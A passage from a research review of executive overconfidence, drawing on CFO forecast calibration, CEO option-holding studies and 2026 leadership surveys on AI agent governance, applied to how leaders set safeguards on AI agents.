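These effects are modest, and each appeared clearly for only one of two measures of overprecision. The CFOs also gave ranges for the average return over ten years, which were too narrow as well, though less so than their one-year ranges. Investment rose with overprecision about the ten-year return but not significantly with overprecision about the one-year return, and the reverse held for debt. If one trait were driving both decisions, it should show up in both measures, so the split weakens the case somewhat.

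The direction of causation is also unclear, since an aggressive company may prefer to hire a confident CFO. Ben-David and colleagues compared the two years before a new CFO took office with the two years after. Investment rose 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of ten-year overprecision, a borderline statistically significant result, and debt did not change reliably. They don't claim to have shown that overprecision causes investment.

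Buying an AI agent is an investment, so an overprecise CFO might be quicker to buy one. Cutting the staff who check it would be recorded as lower spending, and these results provide no evidence about that decision.

### Forecasts of their own companies

Executives may be overconfident about their own companies' investments, even though they know more about their companies than about the stock market. In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues asked CFOs for an 80% range for the return on the investments their company was making that year. The ranges implied a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with more than 36 for the return on invested capital at US public companies. The comparison is rough, because nobody observed how the projects turned out. CFOs who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ones for their projects, which could reflect general overconfidence or just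 a habit of giving narrow ranges in surveys.

Sales are a better test, because researchers can see the outcome. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero 2019, final version 2022) used a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which managers named five scenarios for their company's sales growth over the next year, from lowest to highest, and gave each a probability. If those probabilities had been right, the forecasts would have missed by about 4 percentage points on average, but they missed by 18. As with the stock market, the forecasts were not generally optimistic. They averaged 4.0% growth, and actual growth averaged 5.4%.

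Managers who stated more uncertainty made larger forecast errors, so their ranges were informative. But the ranges were too narrow by about the same amount at every level of stated uncertainty.

Barrero also found that managers extrapolated too far from recent results, an error that may matter as much for AI. For each extra percentage point of sales growth in the quarter they answered, they overestimated the next year's growth by a further 0.2 points. A manager who made the same mistake with an AI agent would trust it too much after a good quarter. Using a model of hiring decisions, Barrero estimated that the two errors together cost a typical company 2.1% of its value. An earlier draft (Barrero, 2018) found that extrapolation caused more of the loss, because it shifts the forecast, while overprecision only distorts the uncertainty around it.

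The managers reported both the forecasts and the sales, so rounding and mistakes in the sales figures would make growth look more erratic than it was, and the forecasts look worse. Barrero argues that this is unlikely to explain the result. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this problem by comparing forecasts from 35,000 US manufacturing plants with separate government surveys of production. Managers' ranges for sales growth were again much narrower than the spread of actual outcomes. Their central forecasts beat statistical models fitted to past data, so these managers were overconfident even though they knew their business well.

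Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, gave more than 6,000 US firms an incentive, over five years, to forecast their sales accurately, and still found overprecision, especially in smaller firms. Unlike Barrero, they also found biased forecasts. Their results suggest that overprecision isn't only a result of people answering surveys carelessly because nothing depends on the answer. The evidence consistently shows that executives are overprecise but is mixed on whether they overestimate results.

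Recent Canadian figures fit the pattern, although Gaboury, Utting and Suvankulov (2025), in *Do Firms' Sales Expectations Hit the Mark?*, did not test for overprecision and stress that forecasts predicted actual growth between 2021 and 2024. The worst case that managers entered was, on average, a 3% fall in sales, but a tenth of the firms that reported back a year later had lost about a third of their sales or more. The standard deviation of actual growth was 33 points. It would have been about 15 if the stated probabilities had been right, counting both the spread of the forecasts and the uncertainty around each. Some of that gap may again be error in the reported sales, and these were unusually turbulent years.

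Theorists now build models to explain overprecision. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) model it alongside another survey finding, that people overreact to news, especially when the news is a weak signal. A short pilot of an AI agent is a weak signal, so after one good pilot a leader could increase their trust in the agent too much and also be too sure of their new estimate of its reliability.

### Learning from a miss

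Many CFOs answered the Duke survey repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could see how they responded to a wrong forecast. They compared 4,643 pairs of forecasts made a year apart. In about 70% of the pairs, the actual return fell outside the first forecast's range. After a miss, CFOs widened their next range by about 2 points on average, from 12.3 points. At that pace, a CFO would need about 14 misses in a row to reach the 40.6-point width that would match historical returns.

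In practice, CFOs adjust less after misses as they make more forecasts. They widened their range by 3 points after missing on their first forecast, but by the ninth response they no longer widened it at all. The worst-calibrated CFOs, who began with ranges of 10 points or less, widened them by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points after a miss, while those who began with ranges above 20 points widened them by 7.4 points. Among CFOs who missed, the next return fell within the range 29% of the time for those who had widened it and 19% of the time for those who had not.

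Learning may not explain all of the widening. A CFO is most likely to miss when her range happens to be unusually narrow, and her next range would probably be wider even if she had forgotten the miss. The same effect may partly explain why CFOs narrowed their ranges by almost 6 points after a success.

Boutros and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the same kind of updating that kept the more certain leader in the pilot example from changing her mind. A CFO who believes that returns vary little holds that belief firmly, so each surprise changes it only slightly. On this account, she responds to the news correctly but starts with a mistaken belief.

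Other evidence suggests that managers also misremember the news. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers kept making overconfident predictions and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those with rosier memories tended to be more overconfident. A written record of past forecasts would help a manager who misremembers them, but would do little for one who remembers them accurately and gives them too little weight.

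### Why rare AI failures teach more slowly

Learning is easier when feedback is frequent. Boutros and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, who found that weather forecasters were well calibrated and suggested that constant feedback was the reason. CFOs find out once a year whether their market forecasts were right, and executives may leave their jobs before they find out whether their forecasts about serious AI failures were right.

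In the earlier example, an AI agent that runs without review has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious loss. Suppose the leader who approved it believes the chance is 1%. Barrero puts the median tenure of chief executives and CFOs at about seven years. The chance of seven years without a loss is 70%, so most such leaders would leave office without seeing evidence that they were wrong. Seven years without a loss would also be weak evidence that they were right, because that outcome is only about 1.3 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1% as if it is 5%. A leader who extrapolates from good results would give it far more weight.

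Executives may also get no feedback on how an AI agent performs. Anyone can look up the return on the S&P 500, but a payment to a fake supplier looks like any other payment until somebody checks it. A finance chief who cuts her reviewers because she trusts the agent loses the people most likely to discover that her trust is misplaced. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, part of the agent's track record comes from a system her company no longer uses.

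A company that audits a sample of invoices every month gets feedback on common errors faster than a CFO gets feedback on market forecasts. The finance chief could write down an 80% range for the number of errors each month and compare it with the audit. Over a year, a well-calibrated chief would miss two or three times, while one as overprecise as the CFOs in the Duke survey would miss seven or eight times and have a written record of it. This would teach her about misread invoices, but little about a fraud that happens once in twenty years. To learn about that, she could have someone submit fake invoices and see how many the agent pays.

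### From market returns to AI agents

The participants in these studies were not forecasting how an AI system would behave, and most were not chief executives. CEOs made up just under 20% of the panel Barrero used, so his averages also mainly describe finance staff. Company size may matter more than job title. In the Duke survey, CFOs of larger companies had a better hit rate, 38% against 34%, and Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher also found more overprecision in smaller firms. Executives at large companies may therefore be somewhat better calibrated about AI agents, but the gap in the Duke data is small.

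Executives can't control the stock market, but they can test an AI agent, restrict it and switch it off. This control might improve their forecasts by giving them better information, or it might make them more confident than the information justifies. Sales are the closest comparison, because managers influence them without fully controlling them. Managers' inside knowledge made their central sales forecasts useful, but their ranges were still far too narrow. Executives' ranges for AI agents are probably too narrow as well, since most have much less experience with agents, but this is an inference.

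Overprecision would probably have more lopsided consequences for AI agents than for the CFOs' market forecasts, where 31% of returns fell below their ranges and 33% above. If a leader puts an agent's error rate at 1%, the true rate can be at most one point lower, but it can be many points higher. If her range is too narrow, nearly all the important outcomes it excludes are bad ones, which reviewers and payment limits exist to handle.

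## Company records on overconfident chief executives

Few chief executives fill in forecasting surveys, so economists infer executives' beliefs from their actions. The most common method, the option-holding measure, is based on how executives handle their own stock options.

### How the option-holding measure works

Suppose a chief executive holds ten-year options to buy 100,000 of her company's shares at $50 each, and she can use all of them after four years. In the fifth year the share price is $85, so the options are 70% "in the money", meaning the price is 70% above what she would pay. If she uses them and sells the shares, she makes $3.5 million. If she waits, she may make more, but she gets nothing if the price ends up below $50.

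An outside investor could reasonably wait to exercise stock options, because he can spread his money over many companies. The chief executive can't sell her options or bet against her own company's shares, and her pay and reputation already depend on the company. A cautious person in her position should exercise the options and sell the shares once the gain is large enough. If she keeps holding the options, she probably expects the share price to keep rising under her leadership.

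Malmendier and Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) uses this reasoning to build three measures from data on the chief executives of 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Holder 67 covers those who at least twice kept an option that was more than 67% in the money in its fifth year. The 67% threshold comes from a model of a moderately cautious executive with two thirds of her wealth in company shares. Longholder covers those who ever kept an option until its final year. The typical option kept that long was 253% in the money, so these executives had a lot of money at risk. Net Buyer covers those who bought company shares in more years than they sold them during their first five years in the data.

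All three measures capture overestimation. An option is worth more when the share price could move a long way, so an overprecise executive, who is too sure where the price is heading, should value her options less. The finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market and the chief executives who held on to their options may therefore be different kinds of people.

The measures also give different estimates of how common overconfidence is. Longholder labels 13% of chief executives as overconfident, Holder 67 labels 51% of those it can assess, and Net Buyer 61%. The correlation between Holder 67 and Longholder was only 0.25. In this literature, "overconfident" means past a threshold that researchers chose, and different researchers have chosen different thresholds.

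### Investment follows cash

In Malmendier and Tate's theory, an overconfident chief executive invests more when his company has cash and less when it has to sell shares to pay for projects. Suppose he overrates everything his company does by 20%. If the company has cash, he approves a $10 million project that will really return $9 million, because he expects $10.8 million. If the company has to sell new shares to raise the $10 million, he thinks those shares are really worth $12 million. He won't give up $12 million to get $10.8 million, so he turns the project down. In this model, an unbiased executive would invest the same amount either way.

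A lack of cash can protect shareholders from an overconfident chief executive, but it doesn't always. If he overrates the existing business more than he overrates new projects, he will also turn down good projects that need outside money.

The data fit the theory, though the strength of the evidence depends on the measure:

| Measure | Classed as overconfident | Extra investment per extra $1 of cash flow | t-statistic |
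|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | 58 of 113 | 23 cents | 2.6 |
| Longholder | 85 of 661 | 18 cents | 1.3 |
| Net Buyer | 97 of 158 | 42 cents | 1.6 |

The third column compares companies led by overconfident chief executives with the rest. The t-statistics allow for similarities between a company's data in different years, and a value above about 2 is conventionally significant. By that standard, only the Holder 67 result is significant. Without the allowance, all three results are significant. The Longholder result also remains significant under a different correction, which assumes that a company's errors fade at a fixed rate from year to year.

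The theory also predicts that the effect should be strongest in companies that would have to issue shares to invest more. Malmendier and Tate sorted companies into five groups using an index based on cash flow, debt, dividends, cash holdings and market value. In the group most dependent on new shares, Longholders invested about 50 cents more than their peers for each extra dollar of cash flow, and this result remained under the stricter test. The other four groups showed no reliable difference. Sorting companies by age, size, dividends or credit ratings gave the same pattern, although the results for size and credit ratings were not significant.

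These results provide little direct evidence about AI agents, because investment here means capital spending, and a company that subscribes to an AI agent will usually record the cost as an ordinary expense. The theory does suggest that an overconfident executive would be quickest to expand a costly AI project when the company has plenty of its own cash and no lender or new shareholder asks questions.

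### Acquisitions

Buying another company is one of the largest decisions a chief executive makes. In *Who makes acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied 394 of the same companies, using a stricter Longholder definition that counts an option only if it is at least 40% in the money at the start of its last year. Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Their odds of making one in a given year were 65% higher.

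When a Longholder announced a bid, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% over three days relative to the market, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. The gap grew to more than a percentage point after Malmendier and Tate controlled for how the buyer paid, whether the two companies were in the same industry, and the executive's own holdings. By their calculation, Longholders were 11% of the chief executives and caused 44% of the shareholder losses around bids. On average, Longholders lost shareholders $7.7 million more per bid than other chief executives did.

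Some of the study's findings are weaker than its main result. The extra deals were concentrated in unrelated industries, where acquisitions tend to go badly, but the difference between related and unrelated deals was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference between companies with and without spare cash. With the Holder 67 measure, the estimated market reaction depended on how many days Malmendier and Tate counted and whether they included failed bids.

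The Longholder label also uses information from the future, so an executive who kept an option until 1990 is also counted as overconfident in 1983. When Malmendier and Tate applied the label only after the option had reached its final year, the odds of an acquisition were 48% higher. That result was borderline significant and based on fewer deals, but the market's reaction was worse, with an average fall of 1.60%.

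Malmendier and Tate cite psychological research showing that people are most overconfident about outcomes they think they control and have committed themselves to. Acquisitions fit that description, and so does an AI project when an executive has chosen the agent and announced the rollout. But a company can switch off an agent more easily than it can undo an acquisition, so an overconfident executive has less excuse for letting a bad agent run.

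### Innovation

Overconfident chief executives look better in research and development (R&D). Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), as summarised by Guenzel and Malmendier, estimated that their companies spent 27% more on R&D relative to assets and obtained 9% to 28% more patents. The patents also attracted 11% to 40% more citations, a rough sign of quality. The gains were concentrated in innovative industries. Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, also found that companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by citations, and that the link was stronger in more competitive industries.

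This fits the argument that optimism offsets an executive's excessive caution, though the optimists may still have misjudged their projects. Guenzel and Malmendier also describe a study of 118 pharmaceutical R&D projects, which estimated that managers expected an average output worth $77.5 million a year, about three times the true average of $24.4 million. Investors expected $12.5 million, and left to themselves would have turned down projects worth funding.

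How much of this favourable evidence applies to AI depends on what happens when a project fails. A failed drug candidate mostly costs the company what it spent on research, but an AI agent that pays suppliers can lose far more than its purchase price. Optimism is therefore easier to defend for an AI product still in the laboratory than for an agent that can spend the company's money.

### Banks that relaxed their standards

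Bank lending standards are the closest parallel in company records to safeguards on AI systems. They limit what loan officers may approve, much as a payment cap limits what an AI agent may spend, and relaxing them raises profits until borrowers stop repaying.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, studied banks over a period that included the Russian crisis of 1998 and the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to weaken their lending standards and take on more debt before a crisis. During a crisis, they generally had larger increases in loan defaults and larger falls in performance.

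In good years, then, an overconfident bank chief would have looked as successful as a merely ambitious one. The evidence comes from only two crises, and it concerns human loan officers and a kind of risk that banks have managed for centuries. Bank chiefs who expected a government rescue might also have taken the same risks even if their beliefs about those risks were accurate. Executives have much less experience of bad years with AI agents, which could make the problem worse, but nobody has measured this.

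### Feedback and delegation

An executive who starts out overconfident about an AI agent could still end up with the right safeguards if she responds to bad news or lets better-informed colleagues decide. Two studies suggest that overconfident chief executives do less of both.

Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015), in *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again*, studied the earnings forecasts that companies publish. These forecasts give unusually clear feedback, since the company soon learns exactly how far off it was. After an error, companies led by overconfident chief executives improved the accuracy of their forecasts less than other companies did. An AI agent's monthly error count gives similar feedback, and if the pattern carries over, overconfident chief executives would change less in response to it than others would. Payment errors may be harder to dismiss than forecast errors, though, because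 the company can trace each one to its cause.

NC State's *Overconfident CEOs Are Less Likely to Delegate Responsibility* (2026) describes a study by Matthew Josefy, Jared Smith and Daniel Greene of 3,690 acquisitions that 1,634 chief executives made between 2000 and 2019. Using stock options, the researchers classed 41% of these chief executives as overconfident. They took it as a sign of delegation if press releases or news articles about a deal named anyone below the top executives. Overconfident chief executives were 10% to 15% less likely than average to delegate.

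The gap in delegation between overconfident and other chief executives was wider in two situations where delegation should help most. One was when the target was in an industry new to the buyer. The other, which gave the statistically strongest result, was when the buyer had many separate lines of business. The theory of managers who keep important work for themselves predicts less delegation overall, but in these results overconfident chief executives also adjusted less to the situation.

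The researchers checked the measure of delegation against official merger documents and found that people named in the press had very likely attended the deal meetings. That check does not cover people who attended but went unnamed. An overconfident chief executive who delegates as much as others but keeps subordinates out of the press release could therefore appear to delegate less. NC State notes that the effect on how the acquisitions performed remains a question for future research.

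The study is about who takes part in a decision, so its closest parallel is who takes part in the decision to deploy an AI agent. An overconfident chief executive may be less likely to leave that decision to the head of security or the accounts team, who know where the agent is likely to fail. But the study does not imply that she will give the agent little autonomy, since she may see software that she chose as an extension of her own judgment.

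The people around an overconfident chief executive may not correct her. Guenzel and Malmendier cite an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times more likely than others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. In many companies, the finance chief would set the budget for reviewing an AI agent's work.

### Other reasons to hold an option

All of these results depend on whether executives who hold their options late are overconfident. They might instead have good news about their company that the market doesn't. In that case, they should beat the market by holding and hold only when they have such news.

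The second prediction fails fairly clearly, because holding on to options looks more like a habit than a response to a series of tips. In the 2005 data, executives who had never before kept a valuable option past its fifth year did so 32% of the time, while those who had done it once before did so 64% of the time.

The returns are less clear. Late holders in the 2005 study earned on average 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year more than if they had cashed in during the fifth year and bought an index fund, depending on the prices assumed. The median gain was under 2 points, and individual results varied so widely that Malmendier and Tate did not treat the average gain as evidence of inside knowledge. In the 2008 study, a similar group gained about zero on average, and Longholders would on average have done better by cashing in earlier.

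A more convincing test separates the executives who profited by waiting from those who lost. If inside knowledge drove the results, the losers should not show them. But the losers' investment was just as sensitive to cash as the whole group's, and in the acquisitions study only Longholders who should have cashed in earlier made significantly more deals.

Executives might also hold options for longer because they tolerate risk or want to delay tax. A risk-tolerant executive might buy more companies too, but she should be content to pay with shares, and investors should not especially dislike her deals. Longholders preferred to pay in cash, and investors disliked their deals more. Delaying tax does not explain why someone would buy more companies.

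Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina add in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2020) that some boards forbid executives to cash in their holdings and that some executives can hedge theirs privately. Either would lead researchers to misclassify some executives. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the effects researchers found.

### Overconfidence or lower ability

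Kaplan and colleagues checked what the option measure captures against a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs. The firm had interviewed each candidate for about four hours and rated them on 30 characteristics. Of the candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those became Longholders. The interviews typically took place before the candidate became chief executive, so how they later handled their options could not have influenced the interviewers.

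The nine Longholders had received significantly lower ratings on ten characteristics, including listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and keeping commitments. Their lower ratings for listening and openness to criticism fit the findings on feedback and delegation. Their lower scores on speed and calm fit less well, because psychologists describe overconfident people as decisive and calm under stress.

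The Longholders also scored lower on general ability. Kaplan and colleagues point out in a 2021 version of their paper that the measure is linked to traits found in both overconfident and less able people. This matters for the study of earnings forecasts because a less able management team would also be slower to improve after an error. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the cash-flow test on their own sample, the Longholder effect was borderline significant and remained after they accounted for ability.

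Nine people is a very small group. The ratings are also highly correlated, so a few weak candidates could have lowered many of them at once. The study supports a link between the measure and personality better than it identifies which traits are involved.

Other measures of overconfidence agree only partly with the option measure, Longholder. In the acquisitions study, Malmendier and Tate compared how often leading business newspapers and magazines described each chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic" with how often they used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". This press measure had a correlation of only 0.1 with Longholder, but chief executives whom the press called confident had 1.8 times higher odds of making their first acquisition in any given year, or 2.5 times with controls for age, education and titles. The test used only articles published before the year of that first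 acquisition, so that the deal could not influence the coverage. More than half of the "confident" descriptions came from the chief executives themselves, so the press measure may partly reflect how they like to present themselves.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried two measures based on companies' earnings forecasts. Chief executives whose companies forecast too high had low ratings similar to the Longholders'. Those whose companies forecast a single figure instead of a range, a rough sign of overprecision, showed no consistent pattern. This is further evidence that the option measure does not detect overprecision, the form of overconfidence that would make a leader cut a pilot short.

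Measures based on an executive's own language are less developed. Juárez's master's thesis, *Integrating a Pipeline of Diverse Data Sources to estimate CEO Overconfidence*, combines sentiment analysis with generative AI. Such a measure could cover executives who hold no options, including the heads of private AI companies. But communications staff often prepare executives' speeches and interviews, and a language model may mistake a confident style for a confident belief.

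### Attempts to isolate the cause

Even a perfect measure of overconfidence would not settle whether overconfident executives change their companies or certain companies hire them. Growth companies, for example, may both attract optimists and spend more on R&D. Many of the studies therefore compare chief executives of the same company. This removes fixed differences between companies, but a board that wants to expand the company may pick an overconfident chief executive to do it, and the expansion would then have happened anyway.

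Malmendier and Tate's 2015 study used the credit shock of 2007, which came from outside the companies. Other cash shortages can result from a chief executive's earlier decisions, which makes comparisons between executives less reliable. Among companies hit by the shock, overconfident chief executives cut investment more than others, as the theory predicts for people who think outside money costs too much. The shock gives stronger evidence that these executives respond differently when money is short. It can't show that overconfidence is the reason, because nobody assigned the executives to companies at random.

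Guenzel and Malmendier describe a stronger design, which Dittmar and Duchin used to study chief executives' past experience of financial distress rather than overconfidence. Their study covered companies whose chief executive left because of death, illness or a scheduled retirement, so the timing had nothing to do with strategy. New chief executives who had worked at a financially distressed company earlier in their careers cut capital spending by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points relative to other new chief executives. A similar test for overconfidence is difficult because a new chief executive must hold an option for years before researchers can classify them.

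The findings have held up reasonably well in later periods. The original data end in 1994. Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Internet Appendix for Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, rebuilt the measures for 1992 to 2007 from databases on executive pay and insider trading, and the 2015 study confirmed the investment result in newer data. Effects on other kinds of spending are less stable. Gala and Kashmiri (2026), in *Only I can do it*, compared US companies' advertising and R&D in 2011 to 2015 and in 2017 to 2022, and concluded that an overconfident chief executive's influence depends on context and changes over time. An estimate from the 1980s is therefore a weak guide to the size of any effect on AI decisions today.

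### AI adoption

As of late 2026, no published study appears to link the option-holding measure to a company's use of AI. The nearest work, Bai and Ringov (2024), concerns political ideology rather than overconfidence. It found that politically conservative chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, were less likely to adopt AI than liberal ones. Exposure to actual information about the risks of AI weakened their reluctance, which suggests that it came partly from mistaken beliefs about those risks. Bai and Ringov measured whether companies adopted AI, not how closely they supervised it.

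The conceptual paper *AI-Enabled Leadership and Innovation Variance* (2026) notes that research has not fully explained how AI changes the influence of chief executives' traits on innovation.

Judging from the company records, overconfident chief executives seem likely to start more AI projects, especially when their companies have cash, and to involve fewer people in deciding how to run them. The bank evidence suggests some will also relax limits after a few good years. None of these studies observed how many people reviewed a system's work or how quickly it went into full use.

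In large companies, the chief executive may not make those choices. A finance chief or department head often sets an agent's payment limits, and researchers have mostly used the option measure to study chief executives. A direct test would also need data on safeguards. US public companies disclose their top executives' option holdings every year, but few publish how many people check their AI agents.

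## Surveys of what leaders believe about AI, set against results

Researchers can learn little about a chief executive's views on AI agents from how she handles her stock options, so they have to survey executives directly. Central banks and universities run the most careful surveys, which mostly cover jobs and productivity. Surveys about trust and safeguards usually come from media companies or firms that sell AI services.

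### Forecasts of jobs and productivity

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are roughly consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer workers is about 1.5% more output per worker.

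Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, and none of the organisers sells AI. The pooled results weight each country by its number of responses (Bloom, 2026). According to Bunn's figures, nearly three quarters of the firms were German or British, so the overall forecast mostly reflects the views of European firms.

Expecting a gain after three years without one is not overconfident in itself, because AI models improved greatly in that time and the expected gain of 1.4% over three years is modest. But the executives had little direct experience to base their forecast on. Although more than two thirds used AI regularly, use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, which gave them few chances to see how it fails.

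US finance executives made much larger forecasts that same winter. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 of them, mostly CFOs, how much AI had changed labour productivity at their companies. On average they reported a gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, twice what the international sample expected over three years. Part of the difference comes from weighting, because the 3.0% average counts small and large firms equally, while most of the international results give large employers more weight.

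The CFOs also estimated how much AI had changed their revenue and headcount. Those answers imply a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025, a third of the gain they reported directly. Baslandze and colleagues think the rest is real but has not yet shown up in revenue. The CFOs could also have overestimated the gain, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The study's Internet Appendix gives some reasons to take the CFOs' forecasts seriously. From 2022 to 2025, their average forecasts of sales, prices, wages and costs in each industry were close to the average outcomes. But averages can hide large errors by individual firms, and the earlier calibration studies found accurate averages alongside ranges that were far too narrow. CFOs have also had years of practice at forecasting sales and little at forecasting the effects of AI. The median CFO reported no gain for 2025 and expected 3%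 for 2026.

As of early December 2026, no later wave of either survey appears to have compared the AI forecasts with outcomes. The CFOs' forecasts for 2026 can be tested first, in early 2027. The international survey's forecasts run until about the end of 2028.

Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a 0.7% fall. The executives' forecast is partly a plan, since they decide how many people to hire. But executives also disagreed with one another in the CFO survey, where those at large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce and those at smaller ones expected modest growth.

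The CFOs also expected the share of employees in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, mostly at large firms. These cuts could include accounts-payable clerks, the people best placed to check an AI agent that handles invoices, although neither survey asked about oversight staffing.

### Trust in AI, by rank

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. Of the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 workers who managed nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*).

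Among the 1,547 managers below executive level, the figure was 34.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the executives'. The difference is therefore mainly between people who manage others and people who don't.

An executive who trusts AI over her own judgment may be overrating the AI, or she may be right, since a model could well give better answers than she would outside her field. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the Charter report, says AI is better at executive summaries than at the specific problems that staff face. If so, executives mostly see AI at its best, and they could wrongly assume that an agent will handle 10,000 invoices as well as a chatbot summarises a report. The survey did not test whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters.

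*AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* (Michelman, 2026) reports on a survey of chief executives by Boston Consulting Group, which sells consulting and technology services. Nearly three quarters called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, and they were more enthusiastic about it than their senior colleagues. Getting financial value from AI ranked ninth of 11 possible sources of stress. Only about a quarter felt strong pressure from stakeholders to deliver that value within six months, so few expected to have to defend their forecasts soon.

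Executives can be enthusiastic about AI and still worry about its risks. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other top executives. Top executives as a group were about half as worried as consumers about whether companies would follow responsible AI principles. This gap doesn't show which group is right, because executives know more about their own safeguards and consumers bear more of the harm when safeguards fail.

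### Deployment ahead of controls

Most surveys of safeguards come from companies that sell help with them. IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and consulting, ran its survey with the research firm Oxford Economics. EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises clients on AI governance, published *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) in March and another survey (EY, 2026) in September. In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* described a third EY survey. Grant Thornton, which published the *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), is also an accounting and advisory firm.

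| Survey in 2026 | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| EY, March | 500 US technology leaders | 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting |
| EY, September | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 47% knew their company had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster |
| EY, December, from EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions; 6% had full controls over most or all agents |
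| IBM, June | 2,000 technology executives in 33 countries and regions | 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance; 11% felt fully ready for next year's agents |
| Grant Thornton, early in the year | 950 senior US business leaders | 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days |

All of these sponsors gain if executives believe their companies' controls are inadequate. That interest doesn't make the answers false, but it affects which questions the sponsors ask and which results they put in a headline. The wording also pushes some figures up, because a sensible leader might decline to call herself "fully" ready for anything, and hardly any company vets a product "exhaustively".

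Another survey shows how much results depend on the question asked. Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million about their priorities. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45% put governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% who named deploying AI as fast as possible. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services. EY's technology leaders look far more reckless than these decision-makers. They may be more reckless, since they work in a faster-moving industry, but EY also made them choose between speed and thoroughness.

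The March figures are also hard to interpret. *The Velocity Paradox* (2026) reports that 97% of respondents called pursuing autonomous AI a high or essential priority. EY defined autonomous AI as highly independent systems able to perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which is far more ambitious than an invoice agent. Some respondents may have had today's agents in mind and others a distant goal.

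Answers about specific events are easier to interpret. IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the past year, defined as unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. They classed 17% of these, or about nine per organisation, as serious, meaning that containment took more than four hours. We can't calculate a failure rate from these figures without knowing how many agents each organisation runs and how much work they do.

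In September's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 36% of the companies had already suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. Although 98% had a formal AI policy, 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems. Those companies can't say how many agents they have, let alone how reliable those agents are. With 202 respondents, each figure could be off by several percentage points.

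The same survey found that 92% of the companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review discovered problems. EY sells such reviews, and the figure does not measure how serious the problems were. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. A leader who bypasses a review may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the delay would be worse than the risk.

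### How reliable current models are

In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, even the best models scored lower when they had to answer easy questions correctly every time, some much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points below it when every try had to be correct. A finance chief who compared only their single-try scores would think the two models were much closer in reliability than they are.

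Reliability also depends on the settings a company pays for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right every time on 67.6% of question groups at its highest reasoning setting and on 35.3% at a low one. The models also did worse with images, which matters for tasks like processing invoices, since many are scans. The nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of question groups that used only text, but on 64% to 89% of those that included a picture.

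People's sense of which tasks are easy is a poor guide to where models fail. Kelly and colleagues had people answer the candidate questions without tools, and across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do best on the ones people found hardest. Models almost always solved logical deductions, which people did worst on, but were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people did well. An executive who sees a model solve a hard problem could therefore easily make the mistake of assuming it can read a scanned invoice.

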